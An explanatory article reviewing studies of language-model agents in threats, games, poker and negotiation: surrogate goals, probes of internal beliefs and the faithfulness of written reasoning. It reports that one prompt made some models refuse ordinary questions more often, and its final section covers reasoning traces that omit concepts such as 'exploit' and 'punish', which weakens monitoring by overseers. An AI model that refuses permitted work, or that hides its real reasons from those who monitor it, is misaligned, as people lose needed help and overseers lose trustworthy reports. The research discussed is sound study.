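Oesterheld and colleagues had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios, then reviewed them by hand and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumors if the owner refuses, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a pointless version that the agent should ignore, in which the threatener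 might, for example, threaten to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

In early tests, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made equal treatment of threats trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote a long standard prompt, with examples, instructing models to ignore threats that don't harm the user and to give in to sufficiently harmful and credible ones. One version allowed only the answer, and the other asked the model to summarize its step-by-step reasoning first.

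They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **A simple prompt.** It explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat $1,000 burned by a threatener identically to $1,000 spent on harming the user. It also had 21 short examples that classified texts as burning threats, other threats or no threat.
- **Three steps in separate contexts.** One call to the model detects whether the text contains a burning threat. If it does, another call translates it into an ordinary threat. A final call, which contains no mention of surrogate goals, responds to the translated text under the standard prompt. If there is no burning threat, the final call gets the original text.
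- **Three steps with a fine-tuned translator.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the two versions of the threat from 71 scenarios.
- **Fine-tuning the whole response.** They trained GPT-3.5 to answer burning threats with the kind of response it would give to ordinary ones, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

The three-step method itself relied on few-shot prompting. The detection examples included answers to short questions, such as whose money the threatener would burn, followed by a verdict. The translation examples showed a threat to burn money and its rewritten version. Both steps have fairly clear right answers, unlike the decision whether to give in.

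### Measuring equal treatment

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in. For one scenario, the error is

(p_burning − p_ordinary)²

where p_burning is the probability of giving in to the burning threat with the surrogate goal in place, and p_ordinary is the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat without it. If these are 40% and 60%, the error is 0.04. The overall score is the average across scenarios. Squaring the differences prevents a method from scoring well by giving in too often in some scenarios and too rarely in others.

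With only 20 samples, chance alone produces sizable gaps. Two identical policies that each give in half of the time would have an average squared gap of 0.025, as large as that from a true difference of 16 percentage points. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the expected noise. If *a* and *b* are the observed shares of responses that gave in, the estimate is

(a − b)² − a(1 − a)/19 − b(1 − b)/19

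Suppose a model gives in to the ordinary threat 12 times out of 20 and to the burning threat 9 times. The estimate is then 0.0225 − 0.0126 − 0.0130, or about −0.003. Estimates like this can be negative even though a true squared difference can't, and they average out correctly over many scenarios.

### What the simple prompt changed

On this measure, fine-tuning came closest to equal treatment, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking of the top two is uncertain because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused so many translation requests that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of 101 scenarios. The simple prompt's poor result is better supported, since it trailed on the other models too.

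The simple prompt instructed models to respond to all other threats as before, but it also changed their responses to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues detected no such change with fine-tuning or the three steps. The simple prompt's effect on responses to pointless threats varied from model to model.

A surrogate goal can also influence an agent's decisions when no one is making a threat. An agent that dislikes burning money might waste resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes in protest. To test for this, the researchers generated 1,216 situations in which banknotes might burn, by accident or on purpose, without a threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability of acting to save the money.

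| Method | Typical change outside threats |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with chain-of-thought | A bit over 5% |
| Fine-tuned model | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without chain-of-thought | Above 10% |

These figures are root-mean-square changes, so a few large changes can raise them a lot. Written reasoning roughly halved the simple prompt's side effects, which suggests the reasoning helped models notice when the extra goal didn't apply. The fine-tuned models also received the simple prompt in this test, so the prompt may account for part of their 9%.

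The simple prompt also caused other problems. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard capability tests with it, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores on those tests didn't fall, but it refused much more often to say whether it agreed with various statements about goals and values. The three-step method had little or no effect on either model in these tests.

The prompt's wording may explain part of its failure. One instruction was to give advice that "minimizes the expected amount of money burned", and the surest way to do that is to give in to every burning threat. The next was to treat burning and ordinary threats identically, so a model that refuses 40% of ordinary threats should also refuse 40% of burning ones. The standard prompt that followed included an instruction to ignore any threat that doesn't harm the user. The extra instructions took priority in a conflict,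 but the model still had to work out how to reconcile them all. A clearer prompt might have done better, so this result is limited evidence about prompting in general.

### Why worked examples are hard to write

The 21 examples in the simple prompt showed which threats to treat as equivalent, but none showed a model deciding whether to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues explain in an appendix why they left such examples out.

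One obstacle is that the right behavior is partly random. If a model gives in to an ordinary threat 25% of the time, it should also give in to the matching burning threat 25% of the time. A single solved example can show only one of the two answers. The prompt could include four responses to the same threat, one giving in and three refusing, but most of the evidence that few-shot prompting works comes from questions with one right answer.

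Stating the percentage wouldn't be enough either. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise, and the models answered "0" almost every time. Newer models still have this problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* asked six models, including GPT-6 Luna, to follow stated probabilities from 1% to 99% in a task without an opponent. None did so reliably without a random-number tool, even when shown its own earlier choices. The tool helped a lot, but someone would still have to supply the right percentage for each threat.

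That percentage depends on the model. A model that gives in to ScamCo 25% of the time needs different examples from one that gives in 80% of the time, and a new version of either might need another set. Gandhi and colleagues' program could print one solution to a matrix game for any model to imitate, but here someone has to sample the model's own responses to find out what the examples should show.

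The reasoning in the examples is also hard to write, because it isn't obvious how a model should reason its way to giving in 25% of the time. The most natural reasoning would follow the three steps in a single response: detect the burning threat, translate it, then decide. Oesterheld and colleagues did not test this version, so we can't tell from their results how well few-shot chain-of-thought would have worked.

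Fine-tuning avoids some of these difficulties by using many sampled responses. If GPT-3.5 gave in to an ordinary threat 2 times out of 10, the training data paired the matching threat to burn money with two responses that gave in and eight that refused. In the version that worked best, these were the model's own responses to the ordinary threat, and they never mentioned burning money. Training on responses from GPT-4, a stronger model, gave worse results. Training on answers without reasoning also worked poorly, though a fault in OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have been the cause.

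### Why one long chain of thought can't guarantee equal treatment

Separate calls helped Gandhi and colleagues' model with games too large for one prompt, but here they also keep information away from the final decision. If detection and translation are perfect, the final call receives the same kind of text as it would for an ordinary threat. The model therefore gives in with the same probability, without anyone having to know what it is. Any unequal treatment must come from errors in detection or translation.

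A single chain of thought can't provide this guarantee, because the original burning threat and the explanation of surrogate goals are still in the model's context when it decides. The information that burning money won't hurt the user may make the model refuse more often. The explanation may also make its reasoning more like the reasoning in game-theory texts.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect when they asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. In one condition, they showed the model a description that included the person's race and gender, then a version without them, and told it to answer as if it had seen only the second version.

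This removed any consistent bias by race or gender that the researchers could detect, but the answers still differed from those the model gave when it had actually seen only the second version. For Qwen, the average gap was 3.81 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.34 when the researchers left race and gender in and gave no special instruction. A shift of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and a shift of 3.81 would raise it to 98%. The gap also grew for GPT-4.1, from 3.85 to 7.25. These models had to answer without reasoning first, so the test is only indirect evidence about a long chain of thought.

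Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. Qwen's messages to its copy often still contained "he" or "she". Scaffolding code can make the separate calls every time, but it can't ensure that the translated text leaves out everything it should.

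### Older models and no live opponent

Oesterheld and colleagues published their results in April 2026, but the models they used date from 2023 and 2024. A current reasoning model might handle the simple prompt's conflicting instructions better. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. But that is an informal observation about research work, and responding to a threat as instructed may be easier.

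The models also had only two possible responses, which made equal treatment easy to define. If Bob's agent could answer Alice's ads with a positive campaign of its own, it would be unclear what the matching response to burned money should be. With more than two parties, a threat to burn money might not affect someone the ordinary threat would have harmed.

No live opponent chose between the two threats, so the experiment shows whether a model treats them equally, but not whether a threatener would switch to the harmless one. Before switching, Alice would have to believe that the agent really cares about burned money. Baumann pointed out that once an agent has a surrogate goal, it has a reason to keep the goal secret, since revealing it invites threats. Bob could announce the goal before giving it to the agent, but Alice would still need a way to check that he had done so.

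Even a threatener convinced of the surrogate goal might prefer the ordinary threat. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that neither side will usually know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. The scenarios avoid this problem by stating equal costs. In practice, if Alice could get $100 worth of ads for $60, she would rather threaten Bob with ads than with burning $100. In the ScamCo scenario, the company might prefer threatening to burn its own money, because that probably wouldn't get it sued, while spreading false rumors could. The surrogate goal might then make threatening the restaurant more attractive, even if the agent treated both threats equally.

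## Why sound reasoning does not always reach the decision

A language model can have good information about the other player and still choose badly. GPT-4, for example, could predict that its partner in the battle of the sexes would take turns, but it didn't use that prediction until researchers asked it to make the prediction before choosing. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu looked inside three models to find where such failures occur. They estimated what each model had worked out about its opponent and found that acting on those estimates would have raised its payoff in about 95% of games. Their main tests didn't allow written reasoning, and allowing it seems to fix part of the problem. But other studies have found agents that write down sound premises and then make choices that contradict them.

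### Reading an estimate from inside a model

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, which later layers use to work out the next token. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some hidden quantity from one of these lists. To estimate how likely the opponent is to play A, for instance, a probe multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w* and adds the results to a constant:

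score for A = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

The probe calculates a score for B with a different set of weights, then converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers fit the weights on games in which they know the opponent's true strategy, then test the probe on new games. The language model doesn't change and doesn't receive the probe's output.

In three games, Sobotka and colleagues took the numbers from the last token of the prompt, just before the model named its action. They call the probe's estimate an internal belief and compare it with a verbal belief, the model's answer when asked the same question in words.

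| Game | Rules | What the player has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated 2×2 games | Two players choose A or B for up to 30 rounds, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability | That probability |
| A larger version of Kuhn poker | Three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds | The other players' cards |
| The Chameleon | Four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, which one of them doesn't know | Who that player is or, for that player, the secret word |

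The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. All three have public weights, which the method requires.

### From observations to beliefs

The observation-belief gap is the distance between the truth and a model's estimate. It was smaller for internal beliefs than for verbal ones in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

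A probe might compute the answer itself instead of detecting one that the model has computed. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the payoffs and past moves stated in the prompt. It did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the model had probably computed at least part of those answers. But it was nearly as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which mostly requires counting past moves. An accurate probe for that estimate may therefore show little more than that the model keeps track of past moves.

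The models' internal beliefs became less accurate when forming them took several steps of reasoning. In one test, the prompt described two types of opponent that played A with different probabilities. Probes on the two larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. When each type also played differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, the probes' accuracy fell below 65%.

The models also became worse at learning from new moves. Suppose type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays A 63% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the correct change in belief after the opponent plays A:

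new odds of type 1 = old odds × 0.28 / 0.63

If the probability of type 1 starts at 50%, a single A lowers it to 31% and a single B raises it to 66%. In early rounds, internal beliefs roughly followed this rule. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct belief changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's beliefs also changed too little in response to late evidence.

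### A correct belief followed by the wrong action

An accurate belief is useful only if the model acts on it. Take a game with these payoffs to the model:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 6 | 2 |
| Model plays B | 3 | 8 |

The opponent has played B in seven of ten rounds, and the model correctly estimates a 70% chance of B. The expected payoffs are

A: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2
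B: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

If the model answers "A", it gives up 3.3 points on average. A more accurate belief wouldn't help, because B is the best response whenever the chance of B is above one third.

Sobotka and colleagues call this failure the belief-action gap. Part of the gap came from a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best response, a model often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was best, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. The bias toward the letter A remained when the prompt listed B first.

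The 95% figure comes from 1,000 repeated games and counts any improvement, however small. It compares a definite best response with the model's probabilities for A and B, so a model that gave the better action a 99% chance would still have room to improve. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's payoffs covered only 34.4% of the distance between random play and the best possible play. With two actions, a player who picks the better one with probability *p* covers

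p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

of that distance. Llama therefore chose the better action about 67% of the time, if games with more at stake count for more. Acting on the probe's estimates would have captured 96.2% of the improvement still available. The models also failed to make full use of their verbal beliefs, so the finding doesn't depend on the probe having read the model correctly.

In another test, the researchers altered a model's internal activity to shift its estimate of the opponent. In the repeated games, its choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. Either the models make little use of these estimates, or the probe captures only part of what they use.

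### Writing the belief into the prompt

If a model doesn't use its own estimate, stating that estimate in the prompt might help. When the researchers did this, the models' actions changed a lot and followed the stated beliefs more closely than the internal ones. The models' preference for A shrank, and they chose B more often when B was the best response, but their payoffs did not consistently rise.

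One possible reason is that a model given a belief about its opponent's move still has to calculate the best response. A model told that the opponent plays B 70% of the time had to compare expected payoffs of 3.2 and 6.5 before writing a single letter. GPT-4 had an easier task in the battle of the sexes, where the best response was to match the predicted move.

### What written reasoning fixes

The main limitation of these results is that the prompts for the repeated games allowed only a single-letter answer, which left no room for written reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting helps most with arithmetic like comparing two expected payoffs, so the central tests probably understate how well models perform in ordinary use.

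The paper's appendix covers GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 mini, which did not. These models' internal activity isn't public, so the researchers could test only verbal beliefs. The two reasoning models' beliefs were much more accurate in almost all tests. They identified the opponent's type more often with red and blue rounds than without them, whereas the other models did worse. They also mostly lacked the preference for one letter, while GPT-5.4 mini still preferred B. Claude typically stated a belief about the opponent in its reasoning before choosing, which put that belief into its context. Both reasoning models still got worse at updating their beliefs as the game went on, though more slowly.

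The appendix compares payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini. Acting on its stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. This newer model had therefore nearly closed the gap between its beliefs and actions in the simplest games without written reasoning. The comparison does not test whether reasoning closes the gap in larger games.

Evidence from bargaining suggests that an agent can reason soundly and still not act on its reasoning. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, such as price, color and warranty. Each copy reasoned before every message it sent. In some conditions, an agent's prompt identified the terms that mattered most to the other side. The results below are on a scale from 0, an agent's walk-away point, to 1, its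 ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. The seller clearly didn't gain, and its small loss could be due to chance. Informed agents usually described the other side's priorities correctly in their reasoning, as expected, since the prompt listed them. But sellers then tended to offer what the buyer wanted without getting much they valued in return.

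Cosentino and colleagues also tried a prompt that made both agents name something to concede and something to demand before every offer. Deals came no closer to the most efficient ones available. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 negotiations per condition, this could be chance. Each proposed trade could make sense by itself but fit badly with the other side's last proposal.

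### Do the written reasons explain the choice?

A written explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. The human checks in the ultimatum game could show only whether an agent's reasoning was consistent with its decision, which is a weaker condition. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested consistency more precisely in poker by checking separately whether an agent's action matched its conclusion and whether that conclusion followed from the agent's own numbers.

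The agents' actions almost always matched the conclusions of their reasoning. When the prompt required a labelled line stating the decision, the mismatch rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A script that looked for Haiku's conclusion in ordinary prose gave a mismatch rate of 26.4%, largely because it picked up actions that the agent had mentioned and rejected.

Conclusions followed less reliably from the numbers. Wang had agents write down their equity, which is roughly their chance of winning the pot, and their pot odds, which are

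amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If it costs 10 to stay in and the pot is 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. Calling is profitable on average when equity is above this. The agents also had to write out a rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The rule therefore required a raise, but Haiku called and explained that its hand had only "marginal strength".

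Haiku misapplied the rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (about 11%). All but one of these choices were more cautious than the rule prescribed, whereas bad arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. In a separate comparison, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons by default, broke the rule in only 3.1% of decisions.

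These departures aren't necessarily bad poker, because the rule doesn't account for later betting or how opponents will respond to a raise. The prompt also dictated the rule, so an agent that copied it out hadn't necessarily adopted it. But the test shows that a reader who saw only Haiku's numbers and rule would sometimes predict the wrong action. In the printed example, the reason that fits the action appears only after the decision.

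Consistency still doesn't establish that the reasoning influenced the choice. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested this by cutting off a model's reasoning after each sentence and making the model identify its opponent and choose a move. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, played 50 games of repeated prisoner's dilemma against each of five fixed strategies and saw only the last ten rounds. Two of these strategies were "grim", which cooperates until the model defects and then always defects, and "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the model's last move.

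| Opponent | Best move | Chance of best move before reasoning | After reasoning | Opponent correctly identified after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 27% | 83% | 88% |
| Always defects | Defect | 34% | 94% | 96% |
| Random | Defect | 32% | 87% | 26% |
| Grim | Cooperate until it retaliates, then defect | 41% | 88% | 21% |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate | 71% | 35% | 51% |

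The model's choice changed greatly as its reasoning accumulated, so the text was not just a justification for a decision it had already made. Its belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice did. Against the random player, it found the right move without identifying the opponent, because defecting is best against any player who won't react. Its high score against Grim is probably less impressive than it looks, because defecting is correct for the rest of the game once the model has provoked Grim.

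Reasoning hurt only against tit for tat, which the model often mistook for a player who always defects. The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defected. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round. If both players have been defecting, the model's expected payoffs against tit for tat are

cooperate from now on: 0 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.7² × 3 + … = 7
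keep defecting: 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.7² × 1 + … ≈ 3.3

In 94.6% of the rounds where the model's final answer named the wrong opponent, it had identified tit for tat earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer. Some of these errors were hard to avoid, since ten rounds of mutual defection look the same against either opponent.

Reasoning can influence a choice and still leave out part of what led to it. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube looked for such omissions by estimating, from the model's internal activity, which words it was close to producing. In 74% of rounds, "exploit" or a related word appeared among these candidates but never in the written reasoning. For words such as "punish" and "retaliate", the figure was 71%. These omissions matter to anyone who oversees an agent by reading its reasoning. In a UK AI Security Institute report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor,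 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

This is only weak evidence that the model left out its real reasons. The method lists 20 candidate words at every token, so each word has many chances to appear, and the written text could express the same idea in other words. The researchers also didn't test whether suppressing these concepts inside the model would change its move.
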